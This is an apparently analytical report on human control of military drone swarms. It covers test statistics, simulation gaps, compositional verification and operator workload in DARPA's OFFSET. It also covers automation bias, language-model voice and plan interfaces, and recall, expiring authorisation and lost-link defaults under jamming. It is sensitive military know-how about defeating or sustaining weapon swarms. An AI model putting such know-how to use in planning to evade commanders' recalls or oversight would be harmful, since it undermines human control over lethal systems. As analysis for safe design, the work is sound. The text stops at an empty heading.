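If a swarm completes 300 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent. A swarm that fails 1 per cent of the time has a $0.99^{300}$ chance of passing all 300, which is about 5 per cent, so we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million. Over 100 missions, a 1 per cent failure rate gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure.

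The estimated failure rate also depends on what counts as a trial. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) reports 140 outdoor flights by individual drones, including six flights by a swarm of eight, in which the swarm avoided all collisions. If all 140 were independent trials of the swarm, the failure rate would be below about 2 per cent. But drones in the same flight share weather and radio conditions, and a drone flying alone can't collide with teammates. If each of the six swarm flights counts as one trial, the failure rate could be as high as 39 per cent.

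Independence also matters within the swarm. If each member has a 0.1 per cent chance of a fault on a mission, and faults are independent, the chance of at least one fault among 100 members is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5 per cent. The chance of five or more is less than one in ten million. On that assumption, a swarm that can tolerate four faulty members looks extremely safe.

If the same 0.1 per cent chance applies instead to a fault in software that every member runs, such as a mistake in handling a certain date, the average number of faults per mission stays the same, but they all happen together. In 999 missions out of 1,000 nothing goes wrong, and in the other one the swarm loses all 100 members, so its ability to survive four losses doesn't help. The records of individual drones would look the same in both cases, so testing them one at a time can't distinguish a swarm that occasionally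 loses a drone from one that will some day lose them all.

Grosvenor and colleagues cite experience from nuclear power plants, where the main concern of this kind is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. A heterogeneous swarm has some of this protection if its members run different software, but much less if every type of vehicle runs the same coordination program, as many buyers want. Separate teams can also make the same mistake in different programs if they work from the same faulty specification.

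Updates also make the test record less useful. Strictly speaking, 300 clean trials apply only to the software version tested. If engineers retrain the policy or change how it handles lost links, they need an argument that the old results still apply, and with a neural network it is hard to tell which behaviours a small change has affected.

The calculation is valid only if the trial conditions are a fair sample of those on missions, and an enemy can make sure they are not. If one situation in 10,000 makes the swarm fly into a hillside, 300 trials in randomly chosen situations would have a 97 per cent chance of missing it, and the estimate of a failure rate below 1 per cent would be correct for random situations. But an enemy who discovers that situation can create it on every mission. Testers can hire people to attack the swarm, which finds weaknesses that random trials miss. If the attackers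 fail, however, no formula turns their failure into a limit on what a cleverer enemy could do. Anyone who relies on test figures, including the lawyers who review new weapons, therefore needs to know whether the test conditions were typical, random or chosen to cause trouble.

### From simulation to the field

Because millions of real flights would cost too much, most evidence comes from simulation. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 recent conference papers that presented new methods for swarm control, verification or task management. Only 8 per cent included outdoor experiments, and 1 per cent used more than three aircraft outdoors.

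Their own tests show how much can change outside. Each drone calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast it to the others about twice a second. It braked if its box overlapped another drone's. To test this, an operator ordered all eight drones to the same point at the same altitude, and they stopped before colliding.

Getting that far took several changes, because the original Python program was too slow for the drones' small computers and radio links were too unreliable for a central computer to do the checking. In the simulator, every message arrived without delay, but in flight only about 60 per cent of the expected messages arrived. The slowest took almost 2.8 seconds, which left just over 1.2 seconds of a four-second forecast. Two of the eight drones had noticeably different radio delays from the rest, although all eight had the same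 hardware and software.

Each drone sends eight boxes in four seconds. If each message has an independent 40 per cent chance of being lost, the chance of losing all eight is about 1 in 1,500. Eight drones form 56 sender-receiver pairs, and a run of losses can begin after any box that arrives, so in a ten-minute flight we should expect about 26 occasions when some drone has no current box from another. Real losses tend to come in bursts, which would probably make long gaps more common. During a gap, as Phillips and colleagues acknowledge, a drone can determine only that its safety is uncertain.

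Radio capacity also limits the size of the swarm. The calculated limit based on processing time alone is 3,968 drones, but the radio network would saturate long before that. A simulation that assumed perfect radio could have run with a much larger swarm and given a misleading impression of how the method scales.

Simulation is useful for testing a swarm's logic. Borghoff and colleagues ran the real autopilot software in a simulated swarm, which let them check whether the coordination rules blocked unauthorised missions. Testing how well the sensors recognise targets, or how the system copes with a contested radio link, needs real equipment. Even for the logic, twenty runs of a scenario without a failure leave a failure rate of up to about 16 per cent possible. All the runs also used variations on one coastal scenario.

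A simulator can also create faults. When Borghoff and colleagues checked some early recordings, they found that delays they had blamed on the swarm's sensors came from the testing software. They then added automatic checks to every run. A real fault that the simulator hides is harder to catch because nothing looks wrong.

### When one guarantee depends on another

A swarm may not work as a whole even if each part has been proved to work on its own. Task allocation assumes that members agree on who won each job, and agreement assumes that messages get through. Whether messages get through depends on where the members are, which depends on collision avoidance and on the tasks the members have been given.

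A swarm can fail even when every component behaves as proved. For example, drones A, B and C might be flying in a line, 950 metres apart, with a radio range of one kilometre. C swerves 100 metres outward to avoid another aircraft, as its barrier function requires, and loses contact with B. When a new search area appears, B and C both take it because neither receives the other's bid. Collision avoidance may stop them from hitting each other, but one area gets two drones and another gets none. The proofs for allocation and agreement assumed working links, but the collision-avoidance proof did not require C to maintain them.

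The collision in Borghoff and colleagues' simulation, in which two drones chased the same target, had a similar cause. One component issued a new mission each time the sensors reconfirmed the target, which was acceptable because the human authorisation was still valid. But the component that chose a drone treated each one as a new job. The specification had no rule that repeated missions for one target count as the same mission.

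*Assume-guarantee reasoning* makes such dependencies explicit. Engineers write a contract for each component, $\langle A \rangle\, C\, \langle G \rangle$, which means that component $C$ guarantees $G$ as long as assumption $A$ holds. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) develops a version in which the component may rely on $A$ at every step and must guarantee $G$ at every step. Engineers then show that each component's assumptions follow from the others' guarantees. For 100 members, this can replace one check of $10^{100}$ joint states with 100 much smaller checks.

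The contracts in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are circular, since each member's assumption is that all the others keep their promises:

$$A_i = \bigwedge_{j \neq i} \varphi_j$$

Here $\varphi_j$ is the promise of member $j$, and the large symbol means "and". The reasoning is circular, but it can be valid for safety. If two drones each promise to stay on their own side of a line for as long as the other has done so, and both start on the correct side, neither can be the first to cross. The same reasoning fails for progress. If each promises to set off once the other has, both can keep their promises forever without moving.

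Contracts also restrict what members may do. At a crossing, two ground robots are safe as long as they don't both go at once. If they can't communicate, each needs its own list of permitted actions, and every combination of actions from the two lists must be safe. One robot can be free to go or wait, but the other must then wait. The contract therefore rules out some safe behaviour, and someone has to decide in advance which robot gives way in each situation.

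Most of this work still concerns software and simulated agents. *Compositional Design, Implementation, and Verification of Swarms (Technical Report)* (2026) covers how to combine separately designed message protocols. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) applies contracts to learned policies in teams of different kinds of agents. A flying swarm would need contracts that also cover motion, radio links and the division of work.

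Some of the theory suggests how to write these guarantees. The motion controller can't guarantee every link at all times, because avoiding a crash has to come first. It could instead guarantee that members restore their links within a minute of any swerve. That would be enough for the alignment theorem of Jadbabaie and colleagues, which only requires that the links over each interval, taken together, connect the whole swarm. The proof of the bundle auction's time limit assumes a fixed graph with no lost messages, so the weaker guarantee would require a new proof.

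The contracts would still need an assumption about jamming, which the enemy controls. They can require members to return to within a kilometre of one another, but they can't guarantee that the radios will work when they do. At best, they can guarantee agreement within a stated time if no jamming lasts longer than, say, two minutes.

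## How many machines can one person supervise?

One person can direct about a hundred machines if they operate on their own most of the time. Nobody has shown that one person can also make careful decisions about what that many machines find, and judging by simple arithmetic, this would probably take a team.

### Fan-out

Engineers estimate how many robots one person can handle with a measure called *fan-out*, which Taranta and colleagues trace to work by Olsen and Goodrich in 2003. Neglect time, $NT$, is how long a robot can run alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time, $IT$, is how long the operator needs to set it going again. Then

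$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If a robot can run alone for 60 seconds and each interaction takes 15 seconds, an operator can handle five robots. While one runs alone, the operator has just enough time to attend to the other four.

This is an upper limit because it assumes that no two robots need attention at the same time. If both times vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing calculation shows that one of the five robots will typically be waiting for help, even though the operator is idle a fifth of the time.

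Taranta and colleagues cite experiments in which one person could command eight to twelve robots at once. In other research, operators could supervise only a few aircraft if the aircraft couldn't plan routes or avoid obstacles themselves. Automation helps mainly by raising the neglect time. If each robot could run alone for ten minutes, the formula would give 41 robots instead of five. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to name one manageable swarm size, because the limit varies so much with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour.

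### Commanding groups instead of robots

If an operator commands each robot separately and the robots work independently, a hundred robots take ten times as much effort as ten. Designers try to avoid this with *plays*, which are prepared plans that the operator picks and adjusts, as a quarterback does in American football. For example, the operator might choose a play for watching a building and point to the building. Software then picks suitable drones and sends them to their positions. Ten plays can keep either one hundred or two hundred drones busy, so the operator's effort depends mostly on the number of plays.

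With the interface in *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), the user draws where the swarm should concentrate, and the robots arrange themselves to match. Drawing takes the same effort for ten robots as for a hundred.

Some of the operator's work still grows with the number of robots. Taranta and colleagues give the example of two robots pushing a box by its corners. The operator has to keep switching between them to hold the box straight. When robots depend on one another this closely, the operator's effort can grow faster than the number of robots.

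Breakdowns also become more frequent as a swarm grows. If each robot needs help once every 50 minutes on average, a swarm of ten needs help every five minutes and a swarm of a hundred every 30 seconds. A play doesn't save much time on breakdowns, because the operator has to find out what has gone wrong with each robot.

### The OFFSET experiment

The most detailed field evidence comes from OFFSET, the DARPA programme in which Northrop Grumman's team had one user control 174 vehicles. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the programme's other main team, led by Raytheon BBN, and their answer was an emphatic yes.

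The study took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, in a mock town used for urban combat training. The swarm consisted of small quadcopters and ground robots, most costing between $750 and $3,900, and the team often added simulated vehicles. A commander in a virtual reality headset saw the town as a three-dimensional model and launched prepared mission plans or individual plays. The robots planned their own routes but communicated through a central program that could also assign robots to each play.

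Two people took turns as commander. Both had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. Sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise around them. Every five seconds, an algorithm used these measurements to estimate overall workload on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes.

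Across twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (about 3 per cent) were in the overload range. Overload occurred in eight of the shifts, and the longest continuous period lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

The number of vehicles explains surprisingly little of the overload. The shift with the highest share of overload, over 9 per cent, took place indoors with only 26 simulated vehicles. The longest spell of overload came when the radio network was failing and the commander was struggling to send orders to a simulated group. In another shift, the team had 140 real vehicles ready, and the commander whose workload it measured was never overloaded, though a second commander shared the work.

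Workload rose when commanders had to prepare plays, pick out individual vehicles or deal with faults. One commander described choosing vehicles by hand as tedious and error-prone. Workload also rose under pressure. When important visitors came to watch, 16 per cent of workload estimates were in the overload range, compared with 5 per cent later that day, after they had left. On another occasion, which the commander later described as "flying blind", the team kept giving orders even though position reports were arriving at least half a minute late.

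Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, often in difficult conditions, but their results measure workload and don't score how well each mission went. On the visitors' day, 74 of the 91 real vehicles set off in the first 35 minutes, many more than once, and the swarm passed 100 vehicles only by including simulated ones. On a windy day, some drones fell out of the sky.

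The workload figures are also less reliable than they look. The headset had no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers never measured visual workload, which one commander considered the largest part of the job. They substituted an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft, which can't show when a commander has too much or too little to look at. The noise meter malfunctioned in every shift, and they replaced the missing readings with random values based on the good ones. The study is good evidence that two experts could keep a large swarm working for hours, but it can't show how an ordinary soldier would cope.

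### The people around the commander

A ratio of one person to a hundred machines doesn't count the other people who keep the swarm working. In the Raytheon team, one member ran the central program, others acted as safety spotters or changed batteries, and the team leader could tell the commander what to do next. Both commanders said that talking to colleagues added to their workload.

Northrop Grumman's team split the work among a commander who set objectives, an operator who gave the swarm its orders, an engineer who monitored the network and the vehicles' health, and an officer who ran field operations. Taranta and colleagues explain that each role was limited to what one person could handle without being overloaded. Eight or nine support staff and a network specialist brought the total to 13 or 14 people for 174 vehicles, or about 13 vehicles per person. Better hardware should reduce the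 need for support staff, but it wouldn't obviously remove the need for both a commander and an operator. OFFSET's manager, Timothy Chung, also wanted a single operator to work alongside a swarm commander, according to the U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*.

Soldiers have recently trained with much smaller groups of drones. DefenseScoop's *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave Desert* (2026) describes a US Army unit with 11 drones and swarm software that let one operator fly three of them.

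### When the size of the swarm changes

The number of drones a commander has to watch may suddenly fall after losses or rise when reinforcements arrive. Hunt and colleagues, at the universities of Southampton and Nottingham, tested the effect of such changes on 34 people recruited online. Each participant watched a series of seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and the participant had to name its colour and rate how much mental effort the task took.

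In the first experiment, 16 people watched between 4 and 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two from one clip to the next. These changes had little effect on accuracy. Compared with when the number stayed the same, people tended to find the task equally hard or harder after a small decrease, as if they still felt the effort of watching the larger swarm. After a small increase, they tended to find it equally hard or easier.

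The other 18 people watched between 8 and 24 drones, with changes of up to 16. When the number changed by eight, the lingering effect on effort disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones gradually and perhaps using large changes to "shock" operators out of the lingering effort. Using large increases this way seems risky, since participants described big jumps as stressful and their accuracy fell.

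The experiment differs greatly from commanding a real swarm. Software could often detect a missing drone, and Hunt and colleagues expect operators to spend more time assigning tasks and handling new problems. People may also do much worse when they have to concentrate for three hours instead of seven seconds.

### Directing is different from judging

With a play, an operator can send 20 drones to search a street by giving one order. If the drones then find 20 vehicles, someone may still have to decide whether each one is military, because the play reduces only the effort of directing the swarm.

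OFFSET mostly tested how people direct the machines. Printed markers, similar to QR codes, stood in for people and objects in the town, and the software used a lookup table to determine whether a marker represented a hostile fighter or a non-combatant, so nobody had to judge from a blurred picture whether a man was carrying a rifle or a shovel. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that recognizing real people and objects would probably produce more mistakes, which could raise the commander's workload.

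Suppose each of 100 drones sends one decision for human review every ten minutes, and each review takes 30 seconds. The swarm sends ten decisions a minute, which take 300 seconds to review, so the reviews alone occupy five people continuously. A single reviewer would have six seconds for each decision.

Five reviewers would also have no spare time, so if decisions arrive at random, they couldn't clear the backlog that builds up whenever several come close together. Assuming that review times vary widely, the average wait would be about 18 seconds with six reviewers and about five seconds with seven. None of them would have time to command the swarm as well, and they would all need breaks.

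A designer can reduce the supervisor's workload by grouping related decisions. One review may be enough when ten drones detect the same convoy. But if each drone detects a different house, approving all ten at once saves time only because the supervisor gives each house less attention.

### Agreeing with the machine

A person who can't review everything may start to rely on the computer's recommendation. Psychologists call relying on it too much *automation bias*. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flight task, some with a computer that warned them of problems and recommended what to do. When the computer failed to warn of a problem, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who faced the same problems without it. Those with the computer also sometimes followed bad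 advice that contradicted instruments they knew to be reliable.

The swarm of 100 drones would require 600 decisions an hour. If its recommendations were right 98 per cent of the time, 12 an hour would be wrong. Reviewers who caught 59 per cent of those would still approve about five. The 59 per cent rate is only an illustration, because students in a flight simulator may behave differently from trained officers. Even so, requiring human approval doesn't guarantee that someone will catch the errors.

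Attention also fades over time. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a moving clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 16 per cent in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second. A very reliable swarm could make this problem worse, because its supervisors would have few errors to find.

Training may help. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew more. However, the participants weren't under fire, and knowing more about AI wouldn't give an operator with six seconds to decide any more time.

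### Commands in plain language

Plain-language commands could reduce interaction time, since saying what to do may be quicker than working through menus. This is one aim of the Pentagon's orchestrator challenge. ExecutiveGov reports that the companies in the challenge test their software alongside operators in the field.

In *UAVGENT* (2026), a language model translates a user's request into a position for each drone and a stored summary of what the user wants, such as tracking a target or searching an area. The model then compares the drones' positions with that summary and corrects them if they don't match. This can catch a drone that drifts out of place, but if the summary is wrong, the check may pass a swarm that is doing the wrong task.

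*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model for a narrower task. Speech recognition software transcribes the operator's speech, and the model turns the transcript into one or more commands. Each command has one of 13 possible actions, a target, any details and a confidence score. The target must be one of five drones, one of three teams or the whole group. Conventional software does the planning, so the model never flies a drone directly.

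Before a command runs, the software checks whether the drones it is addressed to can carry it out. For example, a drone already on the ground can't land. If the confidence score is low, the operator has to repeat the command, and if it is moderate, confirm it. Critical commands, such as aborting a mission, always need confirmation, which prevents accidental aborts but also delays intentional ones.

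Ameri and colleagues tested the system with synthetic speech in 11 regional accents, with and without background noise. They also compared a basic version with one that corrects likely mishearings, such as "drone too" for "drone two". The table shows the percentage of commands each version interpreted correctly.

| Sound | Corrects mishearings | Action correct | Target correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
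| Clean | No | 84.8 | 57.4 | 50.6 |
| Clean | Yes | 91.5 | 75.4 | 70.5 |
| Noisy | No | 76.0 | 51.3 | 42.5 |
| Noisy | Yes | 84.6 | 70.4 | 62.9 |

Even with clean sound and corrections, the system got the action or the target wrong in about three commands out of ten. The test was deliberately difficult, since the researchers left out the target in about 15 per cent of commands and garbled some of the actions. A misinterpreted command doesn't always lead to a wrong action, because the system may ask the operator to confirm it. But the model supplies the confidence score, so a mistake with a high score can go through without confirmation. If the model interprets "drone two" as "drone three" with high confidence, the software has no rule that would reject the command, because both names are valid.

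More complicated missions give people more to check. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), the operator checks how the system has labelled the surroundings, divided the mission into tasks and assigned those tasks to robots. Software then monitors whether the robots keep to the required timing. Checking in stages can reveal a mistake early, but it uses some of the time that giving instructions in plain language was supposed to save.

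The interface in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) shows the operator a short summary, the model's reasoning and its proposed code, and nothing runs until the operator approves. This stops the model from changing the plan without permission, but the paper goes too far in claiming that it completely removes the risk of model errors during execution. A tired operator may read only the summary, which may leave out a mistake in the code.

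Software can reliably check some parts of a plan before launch, such as whether each drone has enough battery and whether any route crosses a marked forbidden area, but it can't reliably check whether the plan is what the commander meant. If a commander says "stay away from the camp" and there are two camps on the map, a plan that avoids only one may pass every automatic check. A good interface would mark the chosen camp on the map and ask the commander to confirm it.

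Rehearsing an order in the same words may not help much either. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) warns that identical instructions can produce different swarm behaviour, because language models don't always give the same output. Designers can avoid this by saving the approved plan and running it, instead of asking the model to produce it again.

### Can better displays preserve judgement?

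Optimists argue that a commander doesn't need to see everything. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares a swarm to a cash machine, whose users don't need to know how the bank moves the money. She recommends showing only the most important information for the situation. Machines should also handle routine problems themselves. In OFFSET, for example, a drone with a low battery could call for a replacement without involving the commander.

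The workload results support Adams's view on directing. Launching a prepared plan took hardly any effort, even when it sent out dozens of vehicles, and the commanders' workload was usually in the normal range. Adams has an interest in the result, since she has led the development of the workload algorithm and helped run the project. But the finding is plausible, because the commander presses one button regardless of how many drones respond.

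Selective alerts could help with judging too. Suppose 60 of the 600 decisions an hour need careful thought. A filter that catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others would send 84 decisions to a person. At 30 seconds each, they would take 42 minutes, so one reviewer could handle a load that would otherwise need five. But the filter would miss three decisions an hour that needed careful thought, and these would never reach a person. Skitka and colleagues' experiment suggests that the reviewer would be less likely to notice them without an alert.

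Missing three decisions an hour may be acceptable when drones are looking for a lost hiker, since they may spot the hiker on a later pass, but when they are choosing targets, each missed decision could be an attack that nobody properly considered.

Summaries can also hide details that a person needs. Hunt and colleagues cite research in which heat maps and other group displays could reduce workload, but operators often still wanted to look at individual robots, for example to find a fault. In OFFSET, live video was not very useful outdoors because the picture quality was poor, bandwidth was limited and drones often lost contact. Indoors, the robots had no connection for sending video. A commander who doubts an icon on the screen may therefore be unable to check it.

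A direct test would be to plant some wrong identifications in a realistic mission and count how many the commander catches with and without the summaries. Used alone, the orchestrator challenge's workload tests could favor the wrong design, because the easiest way to reduce a person's workload is to ask them fewer questions.

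## Can a commander recall or redirect a swarm that may be out of contact?

A commander can recall the members that receive the order and can set every member's permission to act to expire after a fixed time. But no procedure can guarantee that an order will reach a swarm that is out of contact. The time limit also lets an enemy stop the mission by jamming the link for long enough.

### Steering through a few leaders

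A commander who can reach only a few members may still be able to direct the rest through them. These few act as *leaders*, which go where the commander sends them while the followers keep averaging with their neighbours. Rahmani, Ji and colleagues (2009), in *Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective*, describe the followers' motion by

$$\dot x_f = -L_f\,x_f - \ell\,u$$

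Here $x_f$ lists the followers' positions and $u$ the leaders'. $L_f$ is the followers' part of the Laplacian matrix, and $\ell$ has −1 wherever a follower is linked to a leader and 0 elsewhere.

The network is *controllable* if the leaders can move the followers from any starting positions to any others in any chosen time. Herbert Tanner found that this holds exactly when the leaders can influence every pattern of disagreement among the followers (every eigenvector of $L_f$). They can't influence a pattern if their effects on different followers cancel out.

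Suppose a leader at position $u$ has links to two identical followers, at $x_1$ and $x_2$, which also have a link to each other. Then

$$\dot x_1=(x_2-x_1)+(u-x_1), \qquad \dot x_2=(x_1-x_2)+(u-x_2)$$

The followers' average position $m$ obeys $\dot m = u - m$, so the leader can move it anywhere. But the difference between them, $d = x_1 - x_2$, obeys $\dot d = -3d$, which doesn't contain $u$, so the leader can't affect it. If the rates are per second, followers that start 60 metres out of their proper spacing are 3 metres out after one second and 15 centimetres out after two. The leader therefore can't send one follower to the north bank of a river and the other to the south.

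Rahmani and colleagues showed that symmetry of this kind always prevents full control by a single leader, because the leader can't independently steer followers that could swap places without changing the communication graph. They extended the analysis to several leaders by looking for groups whose members all have the same number of links to each of the other groups. However, an asymmetric graph can still be uncontrollable. *Graph Controllability Classes for the Laplacian* also considers leaders that keep averaging with their neighbours while taking outside commands, but this wouldn't help in the example, because the leader would still affect both followers in the same way.

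Adding links can therefore reduce control. If every member is linked to every other, a single leader can steer only the followers' average. In the example, cutting the link between the leader and one follower makes the pair controllable, because that follower then responds to the leader only through the other follower. The pair is also controllable with all its links intact if one follower reacts twice as strongly to the leader as the other does, so a mixed swarm can have an advantage.

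Recalling a swarm this way is easier than splitting it up. If all the leaders hold the same position, the followers converge to it, even when the leaders can't steer them separately. But convergence may be slow. With ten followers in a chain behind one leader, each correcting at a rate of one per second for each neighbour, the slowest-fading error takes about three and a half minutes to fall to 1 per cent of its initial size.

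The theory also assumes a fixed graph and leaders that can move freely. Controllability means that a leader can bring the followers to an arrangement, but it doesn't guarantee that the leader can keep them there. Once a single leader stops, the averaging rule draws every follower to its place beside the leader. In *Leader localization in multi-agent systems subject to failure*, Jafari, Ajorlou and Aghdam propose measures of how well control through several leaders survives the loss of links and members, which is closer to what a commander facing jamming needs to know.

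### What lost messages rule out

Suppose a swarm is guarding a damaged ship, and a helicopter is due to take over. The helicopter must not arrive while the drones are in its way, and the drones must not leave unless the helicopter is coming. The two sides can exchange messages, but any message may be lost.

This is the *two generals problem*. In the usual version, two generals on opposite hills will win only if they attack together, and the enemy may capture any messenger who crosses the valley between them. The first general proposes an attack at dawn but won't attack until he knows the second has agreed. The second won't attack until she knows her reply arrived, so she needs a reply to her reply, and so on.

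No exchange of messages, however long, solves the problem. If one did, there would be a successful exchange with the fewest messages. Its last message may be lost. The sender can't tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way, and the other general must therefore attack even without it. A shorter exchange would then have worked, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest. The generals can solve the problem only by attacking without exchanging any messages.

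Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990) that a coordinated attack requires common knowledge, and that exchanging messages can't create it if the messages may be lost. A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

A simple recall is less demanding than the handover at the ship. If a drone turns back and its reply gets through, the commander knows the recall has worked. But the drone has no confirmation that its reply arrived, so it can't safely do anything that depends on the commander having cleared a route home. If no reply arrives, the drone may have missed the order or crashed, or its reply may have been lost.

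Repeating the order helps with ordinary interference. If each of ten copies has an independent 50 per cent chance of arriving, all ten will fail to arrive about once in a thousand times, but a jammer can block every copy.

### Permission that runs out

The main remedy is *expiring authorisation*, under which a drone's permission to act lapses unless the commander renews it. The commander gives the drones this rule before launch, while communication is still reliable. The commander can then withdraw permission by sending nothing, and jamming can't prevent that.

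Suppose each renewal gives a drone 120 seconds of permission. A commander who stops sending renewals knows, without needing a reply, that every drone that follows the rule will lose its permission within 120 seconds, plus any error in its clock. In 120 seconds a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 3.6 kilometres, so it could act anywhere within an area of about 41 square kilometres. A two-second clock error would add 60 metres to the distance.

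The drones must count the time left on their permission from when the commander issued the renewal, not when it arrived. Otherwise a message that takes 30 seconds to arrive extends the permission by 30 seconds, and an enemy could record a renewal and replay it later. Each renewal therefore needs a signed timestamp.

Ordinary clocks are accurate enough to time when a drone's permission expires. A quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million is off by less than a third of a second after four hours. Deliberate interference is more dangerous, because a drone that takes the time from satellites could receive a false signal that stops its permission from expiring. In a simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, a safety board missed out-of-date readings when its clock froze, and they recommend a separate, tamper-resistant timer. They didn't test whether a frozen clock would also make the board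 miss an expired authorisation, but it presumably would.

Borghoff and colleagues tested how long a supervisor could take to decide. Each approval stayed valid for 15 seconds and each confirmation of a threat for 10. The camera kept confirming the intruder for about 8.5 seconds, so the evidence stayed valid for about 18.5 seconds in all. A mission followed in all 60 runs where approval came after 0, 5 or 10 seconds, but in none of the 20 runs where it came after 20 seconds, because the evidence had expired. A program acted as the supervisor and issued each approval after a set delay, but a person would have faced the same deadline. They therefore suggest basing the lifetime of evidence partly on how long people need to decide.

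Time limits can also add up. In the same system, each mission had its own 10-second lifetime, so a mission released just before an approval lapsed could still be running nearly 25 seconds after the approval was given. The software restarted the clock when it combined observations, so evidence that was two seconds old could count as fresh. A commander needs to know the total time, including how long a drone takes to stop. But a time limit doesn't stop a weapon that a drone released in the last second of its permission, or a captured drone that ignores the limit.

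### Stopping or continuing under jamming

An enemy who knows about a 120-second limit can stop the mission by jamming the link for that long. A ten-minute limit would make that harder, but the commander might then have to wait ten minutes while the swarm carried out an order that had become a mistake.

Short limits can expire by accident even without enemy interference. If the commander sends a renewal every 10 seconds and half of them are lost at random, a drone with a 120-second limit misses all twelve about once in 4,000 times, while a drone with a 30-second limit misses all three one time in eight. Swarmer's operators in Ukraine can transmit only once a minute, so they couldn't use a 30-second limit.

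A swarm that has lost its link to the commander can't receive a new order, so it must either stop, which means jamming can defeat it, or continue, which means the commander can't cancel the task. No design can avoid this choice, as with a partition among the members. Those who favour continuing argue that the commander has already decided by approving a task within a set area and time. Whether this is enough human control is partly a legal question, but the practical objection is that circumstances may change after the approval.

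The best approach is probably to limit how long a swarm can act without contact, with different limits for different actions. A search for survivors can continue for hours, because an unnecessary search does little harm. Permission to use force can lapse within seconds or minutes while the search goes on. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) describes an imagined team of drones that finds a target, plans a strike and then stops because a person must make the next decision. Every action must pass a check against fixed rules that set the limits of the team's authority. The company has an interest in presenting such systems as trustworthy, and the example doesn't explain what the drones do if they can't reach anyone.

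### What to do when the link fails

A drone that loses its permission to attack still has to go somewhere. Designers usually choose among four defaults.

| Default | Works well when | Main danger | What jamming can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | The drone knows where it is and has enough battery | Many drones converge on one place and may reveal the launch site | Sends the swarm home |
| Loiter | The interruption is short | The drone uses up its battery and is easy to find | Holds the swarm in place until it must land or leave |
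| Land | A hovering drone is above empty ground | The drone may come down on people, in water or near the enemy | May deliver drones for capture |
| Continue | Mistakes do little harm, as in mapping | Nobody can cancel the task | Prevents a recall |

Designers can combine these lost-link defaults. A drone might circle for two minutes in case the link returns, then fly home, and land early only if its battery runs low. In a mixed swarm the defaults have to differ, because a fixed-wing aircraft can't hover and a boat may drift if it stops. Designers also have to consider how the defaults interact. If 50 drones lose contact at the same moment and all return by the same route, they may congest it, a problem that testing a single drone wouldn't reveal.

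The designers must also define what counts as loss of contact. A drone that can't receive the commander's signal directly may still receive it through a neighbour. If the drone accepts renewals of its authorisation this way, the swarm is much harder to stop by jamming, but each renewal must carry the commander's signature and original time stamp. Otherwise a captured drone could keep the whole swarm authorised.

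### Orders that reach only some members

If each of 30 drones has an independent 90 per cent chance of receiving an order, all 30 receive it only about 4 per cent of the time, and on average three miss it. Drones can repeat the order to their neighbours, so that it reaches every drone that still has a working chain of links to one that received it directly. If the orders are numbered, a drone that receives two can follow the later one.

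A recall can fail if drones average it with their neighbours' headings. Suppose 18 drones are flying at a heading of 0 degrees while the other 12 receive a recall and turn to 180. If they all keep averaging their headings by the linear consensus rule, the whole swarm settles on 72 degrees, which is neither the original heading nor the recall heading. Drones should therefore adopt a recall in full and stop averaging with any neighbour that hasn't received it.

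Some orders are safe to carry out in part. Disarming only 20 of 30 armed drones is still better than disarming none. Other orders are more dangerous half-done than ignored. Suppose one group flies at 100 metres and another at 150, and the commander orders them to swap altitudes. If only the lower group receives the order, it climbs into the upper one, and only collision avoidance keeps them apart. The commander could instead send the lower group to an empty layer at 200 metres, then move the upper group down once the lower group has confirmed its arrival. As long as the climbing group passes clear of the other, each step is safe even if the next order never gets through.

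### Late pictures and early orders

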